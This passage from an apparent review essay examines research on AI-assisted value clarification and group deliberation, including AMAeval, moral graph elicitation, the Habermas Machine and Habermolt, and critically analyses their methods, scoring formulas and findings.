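The conversations produced little sign of deeper change. In the larger study, participants drew conclusions about themselves in 14.6% of their messages on the first day, when they talked about their past, but in only 2.8% while planning. The researchers later asked agent users how the study had changed the way they thought about themselves, and about two-thirds of the 106 written answers described no change. Some people may have only confirmed that their plans suited them, in which case the programme may have helped them without leading them to revise anything.

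*AI-Guided Value Clarification and Wise Reasoning* (Wen and Ma, 2026), a conference poster, reports a more favourable result from an experiment with 111 Chinese university students. The experiment combined clarifying values with wise reasoning, which psychologists usually take to include recognising the limits of one's knowledge and considering other points of view. The AI-guided exercise improved students' clarity about their values and their sense of being authentic and in control of their actions, but it was prompts in a questionnaire that improved wise reasoning.

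A poster is weak evidence, but if larger studies confirm this pattern, an AI could make people feel clearer about their values while a simple questionnaire does more to improve their reasoning. Greater clarity doesn't show that a person has changed her values, or that she should. The lawyer could become very clear that her career comes first without having examined why.

### Tests of the AI's side of the conversation

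Researchers have also tested how well language models act as moral assistants, without involving anyone who needs help. Wu and colleagues gave five language models four personas each and put every combination through six dilemmas, including one about an employee who discovers fraud at work and one about a successful person whose life feels empty. This produced 120 conversations with three AI replies each, and the researchers report the 360 replies as their sample. Replies within a conversation depend on one another, so the sample amounts to 120 conversations rather than 360 independent observations.

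The researchers wrote the user's side of the conversations in advance. The imaginary user described the dilemma, hesitated or objected, and finally asked what the AI would choose in their place. The principal researcher and a student who did not know the hypotheses rated the replies from 1 to 7 on six qualities: support for the user's autonomy, help with thinking, recognition of emotions, neutrality about values, constructive challenge, and rapport. They both rated about a fifth of the conversations and compared their ratings, and the principal researcher rated the rest alone. The transcripts did not name the AI personas, but a rater could easily recognise one that kept answering with questions.

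| Persona | Average rating | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Socratic, which asks probing questions | 5.95 | 4.60 |
| Guardian angel, which offers emotional support | 5.92 | 4.86 |
| Virtue exemplar, which mixes questions, care and analysis | 5.64 | 5.36 |
| Rational counsellor, which analyses costs, benefits and principles | 4.02 | 3.13 |

The virtue exemplar leads only on the final score, which Wu and colleagues calculate by multiplying the average by a measure of balance:

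final score = average × (1 − standard deviation ÷ average)

This simplifies to the average minus the standard deviation across the six qualities. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers the Socratic persona's score a lot because the persona did well at supporting autonomy and guiding thought but much less well with emotions. If this penalty were a quarter as large, the guardian angel would come first. The ranking therefore depends on how much weight evenness gets, and the test doesn't show how much evenness matters to someone who needs help.

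The rating scale also favours the Socratic persona in some respects. An AI gets top marks for neutrality if it declines to give its own view, and for supporting autonomy if it tells the user that only they can decide. The Socratic persona's instructions told it not to give direct answers, so its high ratings partly show that the models followed instructions. The models adopted the questioning role more readily than the career agent did, perhaps because questioning defined the whole persona, but they had to maintain it for only three replies. The ratings also don't measure whether these questions would help a real person think better.

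Galatolo and colleagues used their benchmark, AMAeval, to test whether models can give good reasons. In the first part, models judged moral reasoning that human annotators had already rated. In the second part, models wrote their own reasoning, and a separate, specially trained model graded it. Both parts covered the last two steps of the researchers' framework, which are deriving precepts from values and checking consequences against them. For example, a model might have to work out what the sanctity of life requires of a doctor whose terminally ill patient wants help to die.

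The overall score averages the results of the two parts and subtracts a penalty for ratings far from the annotators':

score = 0.5 × *F* + 0.5 × *A* − 10 × (*M* ÷ 1.5)

Here *F* measures how well the model's judgements match the annotators' in the first part, *A* is the percentage of the model's own reasoning that the grader accepts, and *M* is the average size of its errors when it rates how convincingly someone has derived a precept. Among 18 models, Qwen 2.5 (32 billion parameters) scored highest at 62.19, followed by Gemma 3 (12 billion) at 61.94. Larger models usually scored higher, but in three of the four families the largest model scored lower than the second largest.

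Models scored much higher when they wrote reasoning than when they judged it. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters passed 98% of the time when it applied precepts in its own words, but when it judged existing examples, it agreed with the annotators on only 67% of them. Part of the gap may come from the grader, which matched human annotators on only 75% of test items and could have accepted a lot of reasoning that a person would reject.

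All 18 models date from 2024 or early 2025. Galatolo and colleagues did not include closed commercial models or reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the systems people use now, and current models might do much better. But a better score would still measure only the reasons a model gives. To find out whether those reasons helped someone like the lawyer, researchers would have to record what she valued before and after she read them, and ask why she changed her mind.

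## Can many people's judgements about wiser values be combined?

If the lawyer says she changed her values for good reasons, a friend can ask what the reasons were and judge them. A community with hundreds of members can't question everyone this way. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose a way to collect such judgements from a large group. They ask people which changes of values would make someone wiser, and combine the answers in a network they call a moral graph.

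Klingefjord and colleagues developed this method, moral graph elicitation, with OpenAI funding. It is meant to align models such as ChatGPT by deciding which values they should follow, but it goes beyond the values people hold now. The researchers object that averaging people's values, or picking the most popular, ignores differences in people's circumstances and discards what some of them have learned. For example, the most popular value in a group could be one that its most experienced members have outgrown.

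### From an interview to a values card

Klingefjord and colleagues start from Charles Taylor's view that values are criteria people use in choosing that matter for more than practical reasons. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it reflects something she cherishes. The researchers define a value as a set of such criteria that a person often attends to together when making the same kind of choice.

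This definition of a value is narrower than the everyday one. Under it, "honesty" counts as several values, because one honest person attends to the limits of her evidence, another to how a listener might misunderstand her, and a third to whether her words feel true to her. A values card records one such value, with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person attends to.

A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviews each participant about a hard case and writes the card. If participants answer with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks what good thing the rule protects. It may also ask about a time when they lived by the value, or about someone they admire for it. They can edit the card until they are satisfied.

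In one published interview, a participant considered the case of a Christian girl who asks ChatGPT whether to have an abortion. The participant said the girl should not, because life is sacred and abortion is murder. The chatbot conducting the interview asked the participant about hard decisions of her own, and she recalled thinking she was pregnant in college. It then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users act on their religious beliefs. She accepted the card for Christians only, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate hers. The chatbot told her that the card would guide only ChatGPT's conversations with her. This contradicted the researchers' plan to collect values for a model that everyone would share. She repeated her condition, and the chatbot thanked her and ended the interview without changing the card.

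The card also omits her belief that abortion kills a child. Klingefjord and colleagues treat statements such as "abortion is murder" as ideological, and expect to find a more personal and relatable value underneath. Sometimes they will, but this belief was her main reason for her answer, and it is what other people dispute. If the interview removes it, people may agree about the cards while still disagreeing about the question.

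The conversation may also affect what people report. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the models not to advocate any values, yet the conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. An interviewer that keeps asking for personal stories could have a similar effect, and the card would then partly describe temporary priorities.

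Before adding a card to the graph, the software looks for an existing card with the same meaning. Two cards match if someone following either would pay attention to exactly the same things. If there is a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it represents her. In the study, 95% of participants felt the merged card represented them well.

### From stories to a graph

Klingefjord and colleagues write the moral graph as *G* = (*S*, *C*, *U*, *V*, *E*), where:

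- *S* is the set of scenarios, such as the girl's question.
- *C* is the set of contexts. A context is a short phrase that picks out what matters morally in a scenario, such as "when advising someone in distress".
- *U* is the set of participants.
- *V* is the set of values that remain after merging.
- *E* is the set of edges. Each is an arrow from one value to another that people judge wiser in a particular context.

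A person considers value *a* wiser than value *b* in a given context if, once she has learned to choose by *a*, she no longer needs *b* there. This could be because *a* clarifies what was important about *b*, which is close to Taylor's idea of overcoming an error. Or *a* may balance *b* against another concern, an idea the researchers take from Ruth Chang. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might use respect for the listener to decide when each should come first.

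A person doesn't become wiser just by coming to care about something else. In the study's parenting case, participants agreed that a person who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser, because both values aim at a sense of achievement. They didn't think the same of a person who moved from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment.

People struggle to compare two cards in the abstract, so GPT-4 writes a story about someone who moves from one value to the other. It first states what both values were really about, then what the person came to understand, and finally how each item on the first card changes. In the story about discipline, the narrator is exhausted from forcing herself to keep to routines. A chat about astronomy leads her to read for hours, and she realises that curiosity can drive achievement better than discipline.

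Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. The software draws an arrow only if a majority says yes. *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same study by the researchers' own Meaning Alignment Institute, describes stricter rules. Under those rules, the software leaves the arrow out if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way or if the answers are widely scattered.

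### How votes become a ranking

Suppose the mutual-help community wants to know which value should guide it when a member keeps asking for help. Twelve members vote on each of four stories. The numbers here are invented.

| The person in the story moves from | to | Wiser | Not wiser | Not sure | Arrow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced give and take | Giving what you can | 10 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
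| Equal shares of work | Giving what you can | 9 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Giving what you can | Care that lasts | 8 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Balanced give and take | Equal shares of work | 5 | 5 | 2 | No |

"Giving what you can" means considering what each member can offer. "Care that lasts" means also considering whether the volunteers are wearing out.

If the community counted the votes for each value, "giving what you can" would beat "care that lasts" by 19 votes to 8. Klingefjord and colleagues instead use PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them. In the standard version, an imaginary walker follows an arrow 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random value. If no arrow leads away from a value, the walker always jumps. A value's score is the share of time the walker spends on it.

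Let *b* be the share that each value receives from random jumps. No arrows lead to "balanced give and take" or "equal shares of work", so each scores *b*. The other two also collect what the arrows bring them:

giving what you can = *b* + 0.85 × (*b* + *b*) = 2.7*b*

care that lasts = *b* + 0.85 × 2.7*b* ≈ 3.3*b*

The four scores must add up to one, so *b* is about 0.125. "Care that lasts" comes first with 0.41, followed by "giving what you can" with 0.34.

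The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* sets out the original design and gives the argument for this result. Suppose Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Alice has in effect said that Betty is wise about this subject, so Alice's vote can count for Carla's value too. But Alice may think Betty's value is wiser than her own without trusting Betty's judgement of Carla's. The institute recognises a possible trade-off between wisdom and democratic legitimacy, and suggests a setting that controls how far up such a chain the final choice may go. Klingefjord and colleagues think their evidence supports counting votes this way for one step, and that longer chains need more research.

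The ranking can also depend on very few people. If two of the eight who approved the move to "care that lasts" had voted against it, the story would have lost its majority, the arrow would have disappeared, and "care that lasts" would have fallen from first place to joint last. A community using such a graph would need to see the votes behind each arrow as well as the final order.

### The study of 500 Americans

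Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose among three questions to ChatGPT: the Christian girl's question, a parent's question about a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework, and a request to describe the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

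Participants liked the process. The researchers report that 89.1% felt well represented, 70.3% said they learned about other people's values, and 75.2% gained respect for the other participants. People whose first answers sounded ideological felt as well represented as everyone else. The Meaning Alignment Institute adds that 71% said the process clarified their thinking. It also warns that satisfaction would probably fall once a moral graph had real consequences that some people disliked.

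For comparison, two samples of 300 people used pol.is, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. Anthropic had used pol.is to collect principles for its AI from the public. The moral graph process got better ratings on every relevant question. But a private conversation that ends with a card about oneself is probably more engaging than voting on strangers' statements, so the better ratings may be due more to the interview than to the graph.

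The researchers also showed participants their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their value was in a fair position. Elsewhere, they describe this figure as the share who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, because a person can accept that their value was ranked fairly and still believe it is wiser than the winner.

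Participants rarely disagreed about the direction of an arrow. Of 71 possible arrows with enough votes to consider, Klingefjord and colleagues dropped only 2 because of such disagreement. They also found one small cycle, in which following the arrows leads back to the starting value, and ignored its arrows when they ranked the values.

The institute also reports agreement across party lines. Republicans and Democrats expressed slightly different values in the interviews, but in many cases a Republican and a Democrat favoured different values and agreed that a third was wiser than either. The researchers found these cases by searching for pairs who fitted this pattern. With 500 participants, some such pairs are likely even if the parties disagree overall, so the share of each party that approved each arrow would be better evidence. The agreement was also about what a chatbot should consider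 when it advises a stranger, and the two groups still disagreed about abortion.

Klingefjord and colleagues hoped that the graph would bring out expertise without anyone choosing the experts. They identified 60 interviews in which women said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of these interviews. It rose in the PageRank ranking as more votes came in, but fell slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This is what they hoped to see, but the result covers only one value, from about 13 people.

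The researchers also wanted the cards to be useful beyond the scenario that produced them. Participants saw a mixture of cards and chose those they thought would be wise to apply in their own scenario. They picked cards from that scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the other two 38.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that the cards generalise well, but the rates might also be similar because the cards were so agreeable and general that they fitted almost anything.

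### Do the votes measure wisdom or storytelling?

The researchers prompt GPT-4 to make each transition look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so a participant who answers yes may be reporting what the story is meant to show. One could easily write the opposite story about discipline and curiosity, in which a student follows every new interest and finishes nothing until a steady routine lets her complete the telescope she has always wanted to build. If participants approved of both stories, their votes would show only that both were well told.

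The same problem could explain why the graph has so few cycles. Suppose GPT-4 consistently favours curiosity over discipline, and helping people think critically over giving them a list of viewpoints. It would tend to write stories that support those preferences. If participants approved of most well-written stories, the graph would have few cycles, but its ranking would largely reflect GPT-4's preferences.

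*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) suggests that text from a language model can change moral judgements quite easily. Participants judged two well-known dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, then read arguments against their answers. About 32% reversed their judgement in one dilemma and 37% in the other. These were older adults reading explicit counterarguments, so the figures may not apply to stories about fictional people. Some participants may also have been right to change their minds.

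Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that bias in the model can affect their method, and say they need to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from participants' interviews. That would reduce GPT-4's influence, but people usually describe their own changes as improvements, including people who have joined a cult. It would be more informative to randomly assign participants to read a story in one direction, a story in the opposite direction, or only the two cards. A reader of the LessWrong post announcing the work, *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, similarly asked whether the researchers had data on how the results change when the process changes.

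Even with a perfectly balanced story, judging someone else's change is different from making it oneself. Taylor's Pete had to recognise an assumption of his own, whereas the reader of a story only has to follow someone else's discovery. The lawyer could agree that a fictional daughter became wiser when she put her father before her work, and still think her own case is different. Klingefjord and colleagues see it as an advantage that people can assess moral reasoning without having lived through it. People may well be able to do this, but the votes don't show that any participant's own values changed. Participants were also considering how ChatGPT should answer people, which may call for different values from those they live by.

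### When a majority calls its own values wiser

Suppose 90 of a town's 100 residents think religious duty matters only as far as it serves personal conscience, and the other ten think the reverse. If everyone votes on a story about someone who moves from duty to conscience, the arrow from duty to conscience gets 90% support. The graph would record the change as a gain in wisdom, even though the ten might see it as a loss of faith.

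The Meaning Alignment Institute's design post warns against using the process for questions where one side must lose, and says the process should resist misuse by "the numerous against minorities". The institute expects to be able to detect such questions in the data, and Klingefjord and colleagues expect them to appear as cycles. But the town's vote produces no cycle and very little disagreement, so it would look like one of the best-supported arrows in the graph.

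A community could guard against this by requiring a majority within each affected group. Some systems already favour statements that win support from people who usually disagree, but the institute considers such calculations unnecessary because so few people disputed the direction of its arrows. A low overall level of dispute doesn't protect a minority too small to affect the total. Requiring every group's agreement would protect the ten residents, but it would also let a small group block a real improvement.

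Another safeguard is to leave out the arrow between two values, so that the graph ranks neither above the other. Klingefjord and colleagues say they did this for about 4% of comparisons, where people could not agree and no third value reconciled them. If an unresolved conflict still requires a decision, they suggest voting or giving different groups differently trained models. Some other methods have the members discuss statements that an AI drafts, and others combine the members' separate priorities numerically.

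### Work since 2024

Klingefjord and colleagues planned to train a model on a larger moral graph and test whether people preferred that model. Klingefjord's *Wise AI* raised $5,550 towards generating synthetic data and training an open model. The Meaning Alignment Institute's project list, *Research Applications*, describes a large synthetic moral graph as work in progress. If AI supplies both the stories and the judgements, such a graph might help train a model, but it would not record which values any group of people considered wiser.

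In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make the moral graph part of a broader programme to get AI systems and institutions, such as companies, markets and governments, to serve what people value. They argue that a ranking of preferences can't show whether someone puts her career first out of ambition or because of social pressure. A written principle such as "be helpful" doesn't settle whether an AI should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. They call for "thick models of value", which record how values relate to one another and what justifies them.

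One aim of these models is to distinguish a change that a person would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation. This is close to the difference between value revision and value drift. A moral graph could contribute a list of changes that many people consider improvements, but it wouldn't show why a particular person made one of them, and neither would a value taxonomy.

Edelman and colleagues also imagine assistants that help people clarify their values. If a user said she wanted to live healthily, the assistant might find out that she cares more about vitality and enjoying exercise than improving her test results. They describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. Their main evidence for the moral graph is the original study of 500 Americans, and no independent team appears to have repeated it. They say it remains unclear whether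 the method can work for larger and more diverse populations, and how to tell real moral assistance from subtle manipulation.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Our Tech* suggests that communities could also use moral graphs outside AI training, when they vote or decide how to share resources. Members of the mutual-help community would have one advantage over a national sample because they know one another. They could replace GPT-4's stories with accounts from neighbours who had changed their minds about fairness, and ask those neighbours questions before voting.

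## Can an AI mediator help a group deliberate about shared values?

The mutual-help community could settle its dispute about fairness by voting for either balanced give and take or evenly shared work. The vote would show which rule more members prefer, but nobody would have to hear what happens to an older member when the app turns her away. Deliberation adds an exchange of reasons. *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation* (Singh, 2026) uses the political theorist Simone Chambers's definition of deliberation as discussion that aims at reasonable, well-informed opinions, in which participants are willing to revise their preferences in light of what others say. The participants need not reach consensus.

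Deliberation can change how a society weighs its values, but it is often slow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give the example of how the United States allocates donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, the allocation system took into account how long patients had waited and how many years of life they could expect to gain. Critics asked whether this was fair to older people and to the most urgent cases. Over 20 years, patients, doctors and advocates went through many rounds of consultation and arrived at a formula that weighs ten factors.

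The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma behind such difficulties. Organisers want to include as many people as possible, give everyone an equal say and have them think carefully about the issue, but they can rarely do all three. A national vote includes everyone equally without requiring much thought. An online forum lets many people argue, but organised groups can dominate it. Fishkin's own Deliberative Polls, in which a representative sample of people read balanced briefings and talk in moderated groups, combine equality with careful discussion but are hard to extend to a whole population. An AI that could read thousands of opinions and respond to each might make it easier to do all three.

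### How the Habermas Machine works

An AI mediator collects a group's opinions and drafts statements for the group to judge and amend. The best-known one comes from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, which named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built it from two language models, which they trained further on the judgements of earlier participants. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on each question:

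1. Each person privately writes an opinion, usually with reasons, in 10 to 200 words.
2. The first model drafts many candidate statements for the group, perhaps 32.
3. The second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, given the opinion she wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the machine shows the group the statements that do best.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, which produces a winner.
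6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner.
7. The machine drafts revised statements in the same way, using the critiques. The members rank them and then choose between the original winner and the best revision.

Steps 3 and 4 simulate an election. Suppose the mutual-help community asks what its members owe one another, and the first model drafts three statements. Under "Balance", members give about as much help as they take. Under "Ability", they help as far as they can, and those who cannot are protected. Under "Need", they can ask for whatever they need. The predicted rankings in this example are invented.

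| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Balance | Ability | Need |
| 2 | Need | Ability | Balance |
| 1 | Ability | Balance | Need |

If only first choices counted, "Ability" would come last. The Schulze method, a voting rule, compares the statements in pairs instead. "Ability" beats both "Balance" and "Need" by three to two, so it wins. DeepMind also wanted a rule under which similar drafts don't split the vote, because a language model may write several drafts that express the same idea.

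The community could probably use the winning statement to run its app. But only one of the five members thinks it is the best account of what they owe one another, and the other four accept it as their second choice.

### What the experiments found

Across several experiments, 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom discussed public policy questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One experiment compared the AI mediator with human mediators. In each of 75 six-person groups, the researchers randomly chose one member to write a statement for the others, gave that person instructions and promised them a generous bonus if the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the AI mediator's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

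That is a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators and had no chance to revise their drafts after hearing objections. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers accounted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no reliable difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

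The critiques improved the statements. Members preferred the revised version to the original in 64% to 68% of final choices. They might have favoured it simply because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine drafted some of the statements without using them. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

To see whether people also moved closer together, Tessler and colleagues asked them before and after the discussions whether they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". They measured each group's agreement as the gap between its two sides:

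agreement = | share who agree − share who disagree |

Agreement rose by about eight percentage points on average, on a scale where a group of five that splits three to two scores 20 and one that splits four to one scores 60. The same rise would occur if one person joined the majority in about one discussion in five and nobody else changed sides. In the first of three samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

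Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any mediator, and their agreement did not change. This is hard to explain if the reasons alone moved people, since these participants read the reasons in full. A good statement may help people see how the reasons relate to one another. Or people may change their views when they learn what the rest of the group will accept, which is closer to conformity than to deliberation. The experiments do not show which explanation is right. They do suggest that the AI was not essential, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when groups preferred the human mediator's statement.

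On average, minority opinions had at least proportional weight in the statements. The researchers placed each opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement, and estimated how much each side contributed to the statement's position. Minorities made up an average of 29% of their groups, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But people still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions that began with disagreement, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

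The final experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly in spring 2023, in which 200 people representative of the British population discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Separate groups tended to move in the same direction on five of the questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit did not change.

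If separate groups reach the same conclusion, they may have responded to the same good reasons, or the machine may have nudged them all the same way. The researchers checked whether groups moved more when the machine's statements leaned further towards one side. They found no clear relationship, which makes nudging less likely but doesn't rule it out. Participants also didn't question experts, as members of a real assembly do.

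These results come from Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. The specially trained Chinchilla did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer model given only instructions. Current models are far more capable, so that comparison may no longer hold, and the AI's lead over human mediators may have grown or shrunk.

### Mapping opinions or delegating them

The mutual-help community might not want a single statement. Polis, the website that Klingefjord and colleagues compared with their moral graph, groups participants who vote alike on one another's statements and shows them where the groups agree and differ. The community might learn that its members form two groups over give and take, but that both want volunteers to have a week off each month.

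Polis can handle large numbers of people and doesn't press them to agree. But it works from votes on separate statements, so it captures little about the reasons behind those votes. Two members who vote for the week off could have different reasons, and neither would find out. After seeing the map, the group still has to work out what to do next.

A newer idea is to have AI agents take part in people's place. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an agent that interviews her and keeps a written record of her views. The agent regularly joins discussions it judges it knows enough about. It writes an opinion for her, ranks the candidate statements and sometimes writes one of its own. The platform uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement from the rankings, and recalculates the result whenever someone changes an opinion or a ranking.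 The user may not know the discussion is happening, but she can correct anything her agent has written. A weekly email also shows her one of its actions to check.

| System | What a participant does | What comes out | How she can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Talks with other members | A report or recommendations | By persuading others in person |
| Polis | Votes on short statements | A map of groups and their views | By voting or adding statements |
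| Habermas Machine | Writes an opinion and a critique, and ranks drafts | A group statement | By criticising the draft |
| Habermolt | Answers an agent's questions | A group statement | By correcting her agent |

By May 2026, Habermolt's 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Low and colleagues used this record to examine how well the agents represented their users. The average similarity between opinions, on a measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.745 when agents wrote unprompted and 0.649 when they wrote after an interview on the specific topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same words. Agents with longer records of their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

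Where the agents lacked information, their opinions may therefore have come from what the language model tends to write about a topic. The comparison is rough, since only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people interviewed may have had more distinctive views to begin with. But if this explanation is right, a discussion among hundreds of agents could look like broad agreement while mostly repeating one model's tendencies.

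The main safeguard is that users can correct their agents. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with what their agent submitted, but many probably never checked it.

### Has someone who delegates deliberated?

By Chambers's definition, a user whose agent takes part without her has not deliberated, because she has heard no claim that might lead her to revise her view. The interview may have made her think, as talking to a Socratic assistant might, but that was before anyone had responded to her views.

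Delegating deliberation to agents may be a legitimate way to make decisions if people choose their agents and hold them to account, as voters do with members of parliament. But few users checked what their agents did. And even if the decisions were legitimate, that wouldn't show that delegation helps people reconsider their values, which they have to do for themselves.

Low and colleagues acknowledge that people justify deliberation partly by its power to change the participants, and they leave open whether delegated deliberation can do this. A user might reconsider her opinion after reading the winning statement. But if she then edits her opinion, the platform cannot tell whether she changed her mind or her agent had misrepresented her. Low and colleagues suggest asking her. An agent could go further and show her the best objection that other agents raised to her view, so that she could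 answer it.

### Agreement on a policy and agreement on values

People can agree about a policy without sharing the values behind it. One member of the virtual assembly might come to favour imprisoning fewer people after learning what prisons cost. Another might decide that giving offenders a second chance matters more than punishing them. Both would give the same answer on the survey, but only the second has revised her values.

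One of the nine questions, on encouraging national pride, came closer to asking about a value. Support rose from 42% to 57%, although the statistical evidence for this shift was weaker than for the shifts on prisons or asylum. A single rating cannot show whether a participant gave national pride more weight or came to understand it differently after reading a statement that separated it from hostility to foreigners.

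Participants' own reports suggest that many changes were modest. They said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of discussions and had not changed in 60.3%. Yet in two-thirds of discussions, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. For some of them, the machine's statement may have expressed their existing view better than they had, clarifying it without changing it.

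A person can also endorse a group statement without believing all of it. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues borrow the term "common ground" from linguistics, where it means whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not it is a deep personal belief. In this sense, the members of the mutual-help community could have common ground about the app's rules for years while privately disagreeing about fairness.

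The reverse can happen too, with people changing how they treat one another but not what they think about policy. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which an AI assistant suggested ways to phrase messages during divisive political conversations online. When one person had the assistant, both became more willing to let their opponents express and advocate their views, but their positions on policy did not change. The greater willingness is arguably closer to a change of values than a shift in policy positions would be, and a study that measured only those positions would have missed it.

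Researchers could test for value change with a small addition to DeepMind's procedure. Participants already write down their opinion and reasons at the start. If they did so again at the end and some months later, researchers could see whether their reasons had changed as well as their opinion.

### Drawing out the values in a discussion

A mediator might help more with values if it identified them directly. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Singh tested whether language models can read a discussion transcript and list the values speakers appeal to, the conflicts between those values, and the points speakers agree on. She used three small open models and six transcripts about public safety that she wrote for the test.

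Two people first annotated the transcripts separately, so that there would be an answer to compare the models with. They both marked 28 items, while one marked 43 that the other did not and the other marked 13 more. A common measure of overlap, the F1 score, counts the shared items twice and divides by everything that either person marked, again counting the shared items twice:

F1 = (2 × 28) ÷ (2 × 28 + 43 + 13) = 0.5

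A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The annotators then met and agreed on a joint list, but their first attempts show how much judgement the task involves. If a model's list differs from the final one, the model may have made a mistake, or its list may reflect an interpretation of the discussion that one of the annotators also found natural.

Conflicts seem harder to find than values. When Singh was developing the instructions, using a fourth model and parliamentary debates, about 74% of the values in the model's first results were correct, but only 11% of the value conflicts were. The model often mistook one speaker's hesitation between two options for a conflict in the group, and it reported agreement when only one person had endorsed a claim. Later versions of the instructions addressed these errors. In the final test, Gemma 2 matched the human list best, but another AI acting as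 judge preferred Mistral. Larger current models may well do better, but a group would still need to check the list. If the software reported that members of the mutual-help community were torn between fairness and kindness, someone should be able to reply that both sides were talking about fairness.

Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a mediator that would keep such conflicts in view. Every draft statement would have to name the value conflicts that remain unresolved and include at least one criticism from a minority. Each phrase would link back to the contributions that shaped it, and participants could challenge a phrase that misrepresented them. The system would choose among drafts with a score:

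score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Endorsement is how strongly people are likely to approve of the draft. Coverage rises when the draft reflects each main cluster of opinion, diversity when it reflects the minority clusters, and erasure when it leaves out important criticisms. Facilitators and participants' representatives would agree beforehand on limits for the four weights, so that a group could decide how much approval to give up to keep dissent visible.

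The proposal is untested, and its way of measuring whether a draft reflects an opinion, by how similar the two texts are, looks fragile. "Members must give before they receive" and "members need not give before they receive" contradict each other but use almost the same words, so a draft could be scored as reflecting an opinion it contradicts.

Some critics doubt that values can emerge from written contributions alone. The CACM blog post *Computation and Deliberation* argues that disagreement and emotion between people help reveal their underlying values, and that the Habermas Machine bypasses both. A volunteer who hears an older neighbour's voice break as she describes being refused help may learn something about fairness that a balanced paragraph would not teach him. He might also feel pressured to agree with her, and private writing protects people from that.

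### What real assemblies have used

AI has also helped run public deliberations without writing anything on the group's behalf. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes Deliberative Polls on drug-resistant infections, held in six middle-income countries. Groups of eight to ten people met by video on a Stanford University platform for about ten hours in total, including sessions with experts. The platform managed the speaking queue, encouraged quiet members to talk, intervened when people were uncivil and moved the groups through the arguments for and against each proposal. Participants exchanged reasons directly and chose their own questions for the experts.

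This role is more limited than the Habermas Machine's, and it may be safer for discussions about values. Any change in someone's values would come from what another participant or an expert said, and the listener could ask that person to explain. The software can still influence a discussion by deciding when to move on or whom to encourage.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) reports a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. Those already sceptical of AI were especially reluctant. Participants judged a description of AI facilitation and didn't try it, so experience might change their minds. But if sceptics stay away, the people who take part will no longer represent the public, even if the software treats them fairly.

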